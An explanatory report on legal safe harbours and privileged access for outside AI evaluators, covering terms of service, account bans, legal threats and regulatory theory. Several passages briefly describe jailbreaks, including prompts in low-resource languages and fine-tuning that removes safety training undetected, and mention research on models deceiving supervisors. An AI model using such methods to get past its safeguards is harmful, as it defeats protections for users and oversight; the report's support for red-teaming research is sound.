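# Safe harbours and privileged access for AI evaluators: regulation that enables rather than forbids

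## What do AI evaluators need that they do not already have?

Safe harbours and privileged access help people outside an artificial intelligence (AI) company test its models for problems, without restricting what the company builds. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects testers who act in good faith and keep to stated conditions. Privileged access is access to models, information or staff beyond what an ordinary customer gets.

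A developer is a company that trains and offers AI models. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators measure what a model can do, and many also practise red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. For example, a red-teamer might write hundreds of prompts meant to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot, and record which of them work. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards is usually called a jailbreak.

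Evaluators who work without a developer's approval face three obstacles. Terms of service usually forbid the outputs that testers have to elicit, and the developer can close their accounts. Testers may also fear a lawsuit. And outsiders can see only the product on sale, not the model's internals, its training or unreleased models. Researchers have proposed a technical safe harbour to address account closures, in which a developer commits not to suspend or restrict the accounts of good-faith testers. A legal safe harbour protects the same testers from legal action. Privileged access lets evaluators examine what ordinary customers cannot see.

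### Who tests AI systems from outside

University researchers do a large share of AI evaluation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) selected 107 collections of red-teaming prompts and similar projects from public repositories. Universities produced 39 of these on their own and 34 with companies, while companies alone produced 19 and open-source communities 15. Of the 22 people who agreed to an interview, 15 were doctoral students, one was an undergraduate and one was at high school. Students have little to fall back on if they lose access to an account or receive a legal threat.

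Specialist organisations, several of them non-profit, test models as their main work. METR, in California, measures how long and complicated a task a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Security researchers, who have looked for flaws in ordinary software for decades, now look for them in AI products too. Governments have also set up institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2024, AISI published a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model (cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Commercial auditors are the newest arrivals, and proposals for them borrow from accountancy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, draws on the American rules that require an audit firm to disclose every relationship that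 might compromise its independence.

These groups have different needs. A government institute with an agreement already has permission to test and often gets access to a model before the public does, while a doctoral student with a paid account has neither permission nor early access.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers test their models, and the larger ones employ their own red teams, but nobody else can check the results. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that developers advertise their systems' safety based on internal red-teaming but do not release evaluations that others could repeat. Developers also have a financial interest in good results. That does not make their tests wrong, but outsiders cannot tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a lenient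 test.

The number of evaluators also matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the request of the state's governor, estimates that thousands of people are willing to test models from outside, far more than developers employ or hire. One person whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had helped run a red-teaming competition that drew more than two million exchanges with models.

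Outsiders also try things that in-house teams have missed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that independent researchers found in models already on the market. One group got past GPT-4's safeguards by writing in languages for which little training data exists. Others showed that customers could remove a model's safety training without being detected by using the developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data.

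Heavy testing before release still leaves flaws for later testers to find. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Amazon apparently did find a narrow one, and the US Commerce Department responded with export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off for every customer. *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces Anthropic's reply that the technique had exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that the company had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks would turn up.

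By September 2026 some developers were asking for outside scrutiny. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI representatives argued that independent auditors should check the leading companies' progress if the government would not regulate. It also reports that recent incidents had shown leading developers failing to police themselves, and quotes critics who suspect the companies of wanting to set the terms of their own oversight.

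None of this guarantees that an outside test is good. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that the field has no agreed scope or criteria and that some exercises may be mostly for show. Nineteen of the 22 practitioners in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study tested models with single prompts only, although real users hold conversations. Outsiders add independence and variety, but only if they are able to do the work.

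### Terms of service and suspended accounts

A developer's usage policy lists the outputs that customers must not seek, such as hate speech, malware or sexual images of real people. The terms of service make this list contractually binding, so the developer can close a customer's account or sue for a breach. Red-teamers can only find out whether a model will produce a forbidden output by trying to obtain it, which breaches the contract.

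In early 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues compared the policies of seven developers to see how far each allowed good-faith research. The US Department of Justice defines good-faith security research as testing meant to find or correct a flaw, done so as to avoid harm, with results that serve mainly to promote safety. The researchers extended this definition from security flaws, such as a way into other people's accounts, to any unwanted behaviour of the model itself. The table gives their main results as of early 2024.

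| Developer | Access deeper than outputs | Legal safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives users reasons | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some internal values | Security, and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | No | Some | No |
| Anthropic | No | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Some | Yes |
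| Meta | Downloadable model | Security only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No, but allows stress tests that users report | No | No | No |

OpenAI added the words about safety research after reading an early draft of the paper, but the researchers still found the scope of the protection unclear. No developer offered a safe harbour that clearly covered testing model behaviour.

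The paper also reports that, to the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The researchers withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot tell how many cases there were or what each tester had done. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

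The one case they describe in full concerns Midjourney, an image generator company. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's co-authors, had tested the generator and published an article with Gary Marcus on its "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, explanation or refunds, which soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars. Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also changed its terms to tell anyone who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The case is good evidence that a developer will shut out a critic, but weaker evidence about safety testing, since the dispute was over copyright.

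Developers' terms of service had become little more permissive by the end of 2025. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found them unchanged in January 2026. All five prohibit some form of "platform abuse", which often includes attempts to breach a model's guardrails. The researchers conclude that the terms would also prohibit studies of how easily users can breach them, whether or not the studies are called red-teaming. OpenAI's terms allow national-security uses only with the company's review and approval, but the researchers found no link to a way to apply. The study covered terms of service, though, and a developer may grant exceptions in a separate disclosure policy, as OpenAI did in 2024.

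Intermediaries also restrict jailbreaking. OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, tells customers in *Red Teaming* that they need prior approval for any jailbreaking because most developers' terms do not support it. Customers who jailbreak without approval risk a ban from the developer or from the whole platform. The social network X, home of xAI's chatbot Grok, announced terms, effective January 2026, that forbid using jailbreaking or prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) to get around safety controls, according to the technology site PiunikaWeb (2025).

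Researchers have also had their access suspended, though the evidence is thin. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned their laboratory after flagging a breach of its terms. The laboratory had been running a red-teaming study, which unavoidably generated harmful text. A Vietnamese news article, *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản vì lý do*, reports that OpenAI notified a security researcher known as log4j that it had disabled his account for "Cyber Abuse". He had been writing about how he took control of his own Samsung television to see what data it collected, and he denied having used OpenAI's tools to look for vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban.

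Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many, according to the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Having an appeals process is an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found none at Anthropic. The figures cover all users, and no one outside the company can say how many were researchers. But a tester's prompts look much like an attacker's, and with millions of bans, staff are unlikely to have looked closely at each one.

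Developers can struggle to tell good-faith testers from malicious users. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose work resembled research on biological weapons. One of them had asked Claude for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which could have been legitimate science. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company could not determine what the researchers intended, and acted because they had also hidden their location and purpose. A technical safe harbour faces the same uncertainty, so it needs a way to recognise good-faith testers, by registration in advance or appeal afterwards, that malicious users cannot easily imitate.

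### Fear of lawsuits

Evaluators can be sued even if their accounts stay open. In the United States, laws against computer misuse and against circumventing copyright protection allow companies to sue people who probe their systems in unapproved ways, though it is uncertain how far those laws apply to prompting a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues describe no case in which a developer sued a safety tester. The closest example they mention is OpenAI's attempt to get part of a *New York Times* copyright suit dismissed by arguing that the newspaper's research into ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

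For AI evaluators, the fear rests largely on what has happened in neighbouring fields. Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026 for *Under Pressure*. Their summary says half had received at least one legal threat, while a passage in the results gives 69 per cent, counting threats to employers. Lawsuits were rare, at 8 per cent of those threatened, and 63 per cent of those who received a threat neither withdrew nor changed their work. Even so, 49 of the 112 respondents said that fear of threats had affected what they researched or reported, including some who had never received one. Several who backed down said that their employer did not want a fight or that they had no lawyer.

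The survey is limited as evidence about AI. The respondents volunteered, the questions about fear covered criminals as well as companies, and few if any of the respondents may have been testing AI models. But it suggests that legal pressure, when it works, can stop a publication long before a judge sees the case, because an employer is nervous or the researcher has no lawyer.

Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises in advance not to sue testers who follow its rules, and some proposals would put similar protection into law. Developers had already made such promises to people who report security flaws, but in 2024 Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A tester who relies on such a promise therefore depends on the goodwill of the company under test. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red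 Teaming*, a summary of a 2024 paper, only a relatively small group chosen by the companies had legal authorisation to test models already in public use.

Invited evaluators can have a milder version of the same worry. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends protecting them from liability for tests within the agreed scope, because an evaluator who sees a legal risk has a reason to test less or soften the conclusions. Either would be hard to spot, since the evaluator would still produce an evaluation.

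### How much research goes undone

A chilling effect occurs when people don't do lawful and useful research because they fear the consequences. It is hard to measure because studies nobody carried out leave no trace.

Longpre and colleagues offer testimony about researchers who waited for someone else to go first and then copied whatever that person had got away with. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they were allowed to publish. Others had a reason to pick milder tests, such as text prompts when offensive images would have revealed more. The choice of targets fits this pattern. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which a researcher can download and attack on a private machine with no account to lose, and on OpenAI's models, which were popular because they were powerful and widely used.

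All of this came from informal discussions among the researchers and people they knew. They call the sample skewed because it includes only people who had chosen to do safety research. It leaves out anyone whom fear had kept away, so in that respect it probably understates the effect. But the group was also campaigning for a remedy, with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, so its members had reason to dwell on bad experiences. The testimony makes it credible that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is.

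Later publications mostly repeat earlier evidence. Stanford HAI's 2025 brief reports that no major developer fully protects outside testing, but that finding comes from the 2024 review. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also quotes earlier work when it describes terms of service as suppressing research. The banned laboratory described in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues is new evidence, but it is a single case. Nobody appears to have surveyed AI evaluators as Doe and Whittaker surveyed security researchers, and such a survey would settle more than another review of terms.

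The 2024 group had the precedent of social media in mind. Platforms used their terms of service to keep researchers away from posts that anyone could read, and enforced them with suspensions and cease-and-desist letters. In 2021 Facebook disabled the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising. Two years later more than a hundred researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. An API is the interface through which a researcher's software draws data from a platform, and Davidson and colleagues describe the outcome as a "post-API" world, in which companies have cut special access for research, started charging for it or withdrawn it. AI developers are in a stronger position than the platforms were. Their leading models require an account and answer one user at a time, so a researcher who loses the account has no public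 record to study.

### What an outsider cannot see

Even if a developer tolerates every test and sues nobody, an evaluator with an ordinary account sees only prompts and answers. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may have refused, a separate filter may have caught the question, or the user interface may have cut off the reply. The evaluator can't tell these apart from outside, but they have very different implications for safety, because a model that can produce the answer but sits behind a filter becomes dangerous once someone gets past the filter.

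Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that to separate such cases, they often need the numerical scores from which a model picks its next word. They would also like to compare the finished model with the version from before safety training. Even access to a version that doesn't change would help, because developers update their products without notice, and a result from March may be impossible to reproduce in May.

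Developers use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, say "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases. Evaluators cannot check this claim by testing through a customer account. A safe harbour would not help, because it protects people who examine what they can already reach.

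Evaluators need privileged access, which can range from seeing a few extra numbers alongside each answer to working inside the company. Developers have reasons to limit it. An evaluator with deep access could misuse the model or leak details of the company's security, and one who works for several developers might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats these risks as manageable and points to other industries, where companies protect their secrets by agreeing on access controls with inspectors.

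Developers who ration access have to choose who gets it. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances of joining its access programmes. Applicants without connections might never hear back, and OpenAI did not have to explain why.

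## How does a rule that enables differ from a rule that forbids?

A law against releasing dangerous models is a prohibition. A safe harbour for testers is an enabling rule, which lets them do what they otherwise could not do, or could not do safely. The two kinds of rule overlap, because a safe harbour protects testers by limiting what the developer may do to them. Legal theorists have terms for who gains and who loses under such a rule.

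### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated four legal positions that lawyers tended to group together as "rights". Each has a matching position held by someone else.

| Position | What it means for the holder | Position of the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The other party owes the holder something | Duty |
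| Liberty | The holder has no duty to do otherwise | No claim to object |
| Power | The holder can change the other party's legal position | Liability, meaning exposure to that change |
| Immunity | The other party cannot change the holder's legal position | Disability, meaning lack of power |

A landowner has all four: a claim that her neighbour stay off her land, a liberty to walk on it herself, a power to sell it, and an immunity against the neighbour selling it. Hohfeld called a liberty a "privilege", but his term is unrelated to privileged access.

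A liberty does not include protection from interference, though people often assume it does. Hohfeld imagines the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, without agreeing to leave him alone while he tries. He wrongs nobody if he eats it, and an owner who holds on to the dish so tightly that he can't eat wrongs nobody either. A tester is in much the same position when a developer tolerates red-teaming but remains free to close the tester's account.

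Powers are the hardest of the four to explain if law is seen as a list of orders. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that confer powers. Power-conferring rules let people change their legal relations if they choose. The rules for making a will, for example, do not order anyone to make one. Someone who forgets the witnesses commits no offence, but the will is invalid.

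### Not forbidden and expressly permitted

Nobody can list every possible act in advance, so any set of rules leaves some acts unmentioned. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963), in *The Analysis of Norms*, says that an act is permitted in the weak sense if no rule forbids it. It is permitted in the strong sense if the authority has also considered it and decided to allow it. New acts keep appearing as people acquire new skills. In his example, nobody could get drunk before someone discovered how to distil alcohol, so lawgivers did not have to decide what to do about drunkenness until then.

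Prompting a chatbot to misbehave is a new kind of act, while the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of the computer-misuse laws that testers fear, dates from 1986. If the Act does not cover adversarial prompts, red-teamers have a weak permission under it, meaning only that it does not forbid what they do. Without an express permission, they have to guess how a court would read the Act, and a cautious university lawyer may guess differently from a bold student.

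A lawgiver can also cover acts it has never ruled on with a general rule that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The reverse rule, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, leads to a contradiction, because both doing and not doing such an act would be forbidden. A narrower version, in which people need permission to act but not to refrain, avoids this problem. OpenRouter's requirement of prior approval for any jailbreaking follows this pattern, and it leaves testers worse off than if OpenRouter had said nothing about it.

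Strong permissions also vary in strength. An authority may tolerate an act, forbid others to prevent it, or command others to make it possible. Von Wright reserves "enabling" for making an act possible, which demands more than not hindering it. His example is a constitution that grants every citizen a right to work. If no employer has a job for Mr X, nobody has hindered him, yet his right is empty unless someone has a duty to find him a job. Likewise, if a doctoral student has full permission to study a model's internals but no access to them, that permission is empty unless someone has a duty to provide access.

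An authority that tolerates an act may be stating that it does not currently intend to interfere, or it may be promising not to. Only a promise binds the authority, so on this view, when it gives permission, it prohibits itself from interfering.

Philosophers still disagree about whether permission is a separate kind of rule. Von Wright rejected the idea that permission is merely the absence of a prohibition, but left open whether it reduces to prohibitions on interference. Ross (1968), in *Directives and Norms*, disputed von Wright's claim that permission cannot be defined as the negation of obligation. Zirk-Sadowski (2020), in *The Normative Permission and Legal Utterances*, argues against reducing all norms to commands and prohibitions. A tester can leave this question unsettled, but needs to know whether the developer has made a promise or only described its current policy.

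### Four measures compared

Hohfeld's terms show how differently four measures treat an evaluator, even though all of them count as enabling.

| Measure | What the evaluator gains | What the developer gives up or owes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver of lawsuits | Liberty to run tests that the terms forbid, and immunity from suit if the waiver is irrevocable | Its claim under the terms and its freedom to sue | Does not bind prosecutors or other companies |
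| Promise not to suspend accounts | Claim to keep the account | Duty not to close it over good-faith research | Does not rule out a lawsuit |
| Revocable access programme | Liberty to use the extra access while it lasts | Little, since it can end the access | Evaluator has no claim to join or stay |
| Statutory right of access | Claim to access, and often a power to demand it | Duty to admit the evaluator, which it cannot cancel | Useless to evaluators who don't qualify or can't afford the work |

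Under a model waiver that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024, the developer would treat good-faith research as authorised under computer-misuse law, not sue for circumventing copyright protection, and suspend any contrary terms for the purpose of the research. This would give the tester a liberty to do the research, because the developer would no longer have a claim that the tester refrain from it.

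It is less clear whether a developer's promise not to sue would also give the tester an immunity. Hohfeld discusses a landowner who has contracted with one person not to sell to another. The owner still has the power to sell, but doing so would breach the contract. Similarly, a developer that has promised not to sue might still be able to start a case and merely owe the tester compensation. A tester with a full immunity could expect the court to dismiss the case, which matters to someone who can't pay a lawyer while it runs.

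A waiver also binds only the developer that gives it. Longpre and colleagues say their proposed waiver would cover civil claims but not crimes, and asking a model for certain kinds of image is a crime in some places, even for research. Only the government could protect testers from prosecution. If someone other than the developer sued a tester, the developer would at most, under their draft, make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

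The promise about accounts works differently. Ordinary terms give a developer the power to close an account, and the promise adds a duty not to use that power against good-faith testers. How much the tester gains depends on the wording. Longpre and colleagues' draft commits the developer only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers, but it adds an appeals process and a commitment to reinstate those wrongly penalised.

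A revocable access programme resembles an ordinary offer to sell something, which the seller can usually withdraw before anyone accepts. Hohfeld contrasts this with an option the buyer has paid for, which gives the buyer a power that the seller can't take away. A developer could make its programme more like an option by signing a fixed-term contract. Without one, the developer can withdraw access halfway through a study, and an evaluator who knows this has a reason not to annoy the developer.

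The best comparison for a statutory right of access is Hohfeld's example of the innkeeper. A traveller who applies properly and offers to pay places the innkeeper under a duty to take him in. The innkeeper can avoid such duties only by going out of business. A law could give qualified evaluators a similar power, so that a valid application would oblige the developer to open the model to them.

The promise and the statutory right both enable the evaluator by binding the developer, so the same rule can enable one party and restrict another. An access duty still differs from a ban on dangerous models, because a developer that has to admit evaluators remains free to train and sell any model it likes, including one the evaluators have shown to be unsafe.

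### A researcher's decision

A small calculation shows how a safe harbour can change what a researcher does. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a test is worth 20 to the researcher, counting money, career and satisfaction in the same units. There is a 10 per cent chance of a suspension, which would cost 50, and a 1 per cent chance of a lawsuit, which would cost 2,000. The expected cost is:

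10% × 50 + 1% × 2,000 = 5 + 20 = 25

This exceeds 20, so the researcher doesn't run the test. Now suppose that a legal safe harbour cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 0.1 per cent:

10% × 50 + 0.1% × 2,000 = 5 + 2 = 7

The researcher now expects a net gain of 13 and runs the test. A much weaker legal safe harbour would have been enough, as long as it brought the lawsuit risk below 0.75 per cent. A technical safe harbour alone would not have helped much, because even if it removed every risk of suspension, the expected cost would still be 20 and the researcher would only break even. For a smaller test, worth 6, the legal safe harbour alone would leave the expected cost too high, and the researcher would need both.

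The 20 includes only the researcher's gain. A test that exposes a flaw affecting millions of users may be worth far more to them, but they don't pay the researcher or share the risk. The main economic argument for a safe harbour is that the person who decides whether to test bears all the risk and gets only a small part of the benefit.

The calculation leaves out two reasons why real researchers would be more cautious. First, they act on the risk they perceive, as Doe and Whittaker's survey suggests, so a vague waiver may reduce the actual risk without reassuring anyone. Second, someone who would be ruined by losing 2,000 will treat a 0.1 per cent chance of that as worse than a certain loss of 2.

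Developers worry that a safe harbour would also shelter attackers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what people did, judged afterwards, rather than on who they say they are. Testers would have to stay within scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harm and leave other people's data alone. Someone who extracts malware instructions in order to use them fails these conditions, so the expected cost stays at 25 or more. Defamation law has long worked similarly. Certain statements have a conditional privilege, as Hohfeld notes, and a speaker who acts out of malice loses it.

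This argument is strong for lawsuits, because a court judges conduct after the event. It is weaker for blocking accounts, because a developer has to decide within hours or days whether to block a suspicious user, and an attacker posing as a researcher might gain time. Judging conduct afterwards also doesn't deter attackers who expect never to be identified.

### What a regulator must know, and who pays for mistakes

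Suppose a government is worried about models that help people make biological weapons. It could ban the release of any model that gives serious help. Or it could give qualified testers a right to examine models for this ability.

To write the ban, the government has to decide what counts as serious help and how to measure it, possibly for models that don't exist yet. If it sets the line badly, a dangerous model can still satisfy the rule. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, a study of how governments regulate business, describe how firms exploit loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them. They also note that regulators have to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

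To write the testing rule, the government has to decide who qualifies and what precautions they must take. That also requires knowledge, but the government doesn't need to know beforehand what is wrong with the models. The testers can look for dangers that nobody had thought of when the rule was written.

The two rules also go wrong in different ways. If the ban is too broad, the developer loses sales and will complain loudly, and the public loses a useful product. If it is too narrow, the public bears the risk. If the testing rule is too generous, the developer may lose some of its secrets, or the public may be exposed to a tester who misuses what he learns. If it is too strict, useful tests don't happen, and the public never hears about the flaws they would have found.

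The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A developer that does nothing complies with a ban on release. Under a safe harbour, if no evaluator has the money or interest to run a test, any flaw remains and nobody has broken a rule. The same is true if a developer ignores an evaluator's report of a flaw. An access duty is stricter, because a developer that ignores a valid application breaks the law. But the duty has no effect until somebody applies, and it doesn't oblige the developer to fix anything.

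The case for enabling rules is strongest when the government knows little about the danger and outsiders could find out more. The case for prohibition is strongest when the harm is already well understood and too serious to risk, particularly if the developer would profit from ignoring a warning. Both arguments apply to biological weapons, because the harm is clearly intolerable but it is hard to tell which models contribute to it. So a government might want to use testing to discover which models are dangerous and a prohibition to keep those models off the market.

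### Combining cooperation with punishment

Ayres and Braithwaite's book is the best-known argument for mixing the two approaches. It is about how regulators enforce rules on mines, nursing homes and drug companies, rather than about AI or whom rules enable. But it addresses the similar problem of how to get information and cooperation from companies that might abuse the regulator's trust.

They argue that companies respond to more than penalties. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements where regulators never prosecuted anyone. A regulator that treats cooperative managers as criminals insults them and loses their goodwill, and its inspectors end up spending more time in court than on inspections. But companies that care mainly about profit will exploit a regulator that relies only on persuasion.

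Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend a strategy called tit-for-tat. The regulator cooperates first, punishes a company that cheats, and goes back to cooperating once the company does. They add an "enforcement pyramid", a series of increasingly severe responses. One version starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end at the bottom of the pyramid, because companies know what could follow.

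The middle steps of the enforcement pyramid matter as much as the top one. If a regulator's only sanction is to take a television station off the air, it will hardly ever use it, and the station knows this. An AI regulator that could only ban a model outright would have the same problem with a developer that delayed an evaluator's access by a month. Voluntary safe harbours and access programmes are at the other extreme, with nothing stronger than persuasion to back them.

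Regulators also learn more when their contact with companies is friendly. Braithwaite saw managers in mines and nursing homes take inspectors aside to point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who arrived as tough law enforcers learned much less. This is evidence that cooperation and punishment can support each other, since a regulator can use what it learns from one manager to act against someone else in the company. It is uncertain whether staff at AI developers would behave like these managers.

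Regulators who cooperate closely with an industry may start to serve it. Grabosky and Braithwaite's study of 96 Australian agencies found that agencies were less likely to prosecute if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and hired many of them from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite, whose book discusses the study, point out that these conditions encourage both useful cooperation and corruption. There are also few leading AI developers, and the same small group of specialists may test their models repeatedly.

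Their remedy, "tripartism", brings in an outside group such as a trade union or an environmental organisation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and be able to sue or prosecute if the regulator failed to act. In Hohfeld's terms, the group would have claims to information and a power to start proceedings. By the time of the book, most Australian states had moved towards giving elected union safety representatives similar rights in the workplace. An AI evaluator with a safe harbour and privileged access would get at most the information. It would have no seat at the negotiations and no power to enforce, so it would depend on the developer or the government to act on its findings.

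Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical, and warn that tripartism fails if the outside group lacks money and expertise. The evidence for their wider approach is mixed in quality. The Australian study found that some agencies with drastic powers hardly ever used them, which fits the pyramid, but its data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime, but he chose the studies and is one of the approach's inventors. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) asks what such theories offer regulators who have trouble detecting problems. A regulator can move up the pyramid only once it knows that something is wrong, and for AI models that knowledge may have to come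 from outside evaluators.

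## What does a company's own safe harbour promise?

A developer can protect outside testers without waiting for a law, by publishing a promise and keeping it. Longpre and colleagues drafted such a promise in 2024, with American law in mind. It has one part about lawsuits, another about accounts, and a list of duties the researcher accepts in return.

### The promise about lawsuits

Under the draft, the developer promises neither to bring nor to threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research within its rules. Including threats is important, because Doe and Whittaker's survey found that security researchers receive far more threats than lawsuits. Four narrower commitments follow:

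- The developer gives up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets companies sue people who get around technical barriers protecting copyrighted work.
- It declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A company that sues under that Act has to show that someone used a computer without authorisation or went beyond it, so the declaration removes the basis of the claim.
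- It waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. Without this waiver, it could still sue for breach of contract. The waiver covers only the research, so a tester who also uses the account to send spam is still in breach.
- If someone else sues the researcher, the developer will take steps to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

The last commitment may sound stronger than it is, because the draft doesn't commit the developer to pay a researcher's legal costs, even though the paper's abstract uses the word "indemnifying", which usually means covering someone's losses.

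### The promise about accounts

The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, and would hear their appeals and restore wrongly closed accounts. It would also promise not to limit research for being against the company's interests, and would run an access programme in which independent reviewers assess proposals openly and promptly.

The commitment about the company's interests would be hard to enforce, because a developer will rarely admit that it blocked a study to avoid embarrassment. Open review helps a little, since applicants who receive reasons can dispute them. The remedy is also limited, because many researchers use the same account for their other work and the draft offers them nothing for the weeks they lose while they appeal.

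### What the researcher owes in return

The researcher may study any behaviour of the AI system, including outputs the usage policy forbids, but only on systems the developer has listed as open to testing. She must report flaws promptly and avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or invading anyone's privacy. If a test exposes other people's data, she must stop, report the exposure at once and delete every copy of the data.

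The evaluator must also keep the details of a flaw confidential for a period agreed in advance, usually 90 days from her report, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal. This gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers read about it, while the time limit prevents the developer from suppressing the report.

This arrangement comes from ordinary software, where a company can usually repair a flaw with a patch. Flaws in a model's behaviour are often harder to fix. In the rules for its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, OpenAI tells testers that model safety problems are not individual bugs it can fix directly and often require substantial research. A jailbreak may still work after 90 days, and the researcher then has to decide whether to publish it. If she describes the flaw but withholds the prompts, other researchers will find it harder to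 check her results. Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among researchers about whether to release prompts.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for a legal safe harbour is that the company must not have "sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. Otherwise, a company could withdraw protection from anyone it wanted to sue. Their proposal would protect anyone who followed the rules and could justify their actions in court if necessary. A court is more neutral than the developer, but slow and expensive.

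HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other businesses, recommends a compromise in which the researcher and the company try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted practice in security research. It doesn't name anyone to settle a disagreement about what accepted practice is.

### Approval before or after the research

Courts are too slow to settle disputes about accounts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies could approve researchers in advance. These might be universities, charities or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), an American public programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers. Each body would get its own access keys from the developer, choose who could use them, and be responsible for any misuse traced to its keys. The University of Michigan had already acted as a go-between for researchers who studied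 Meta's social media data.

Delegation would spare developers the work of vetting thousands of people and make it harder for them to favour their friends. But a developer could still choose only a few partners, or leave out organisations that criticise it, so the paper proposes that NAIRR help select the partners. A university that is responsible for misuse has a reason to turn down the riskiest tests, which may be the most useful.

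The alternative is to review a case after the developer has suspended someone. Researchers wouldn't need permission to start, but a study would stop during the appeal, which the paper suggests limiting to about 30 days.

An appendix to the paper combines the two approaches. Researchers would register their names, institutions, access keys, timetable and the forbidden topics they planned to test. If the developer's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration form and could suspend the account if they found none. If they found one, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden prompts matched the declared topics and dates, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A developer that still had concerns could suspend the account and then contact the researcher's supervisor, so registration would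 make suspension less likely but not rule it out.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

After reading the draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". When the researchers emailed to ask how its usage policy applied to research, they got no reply.

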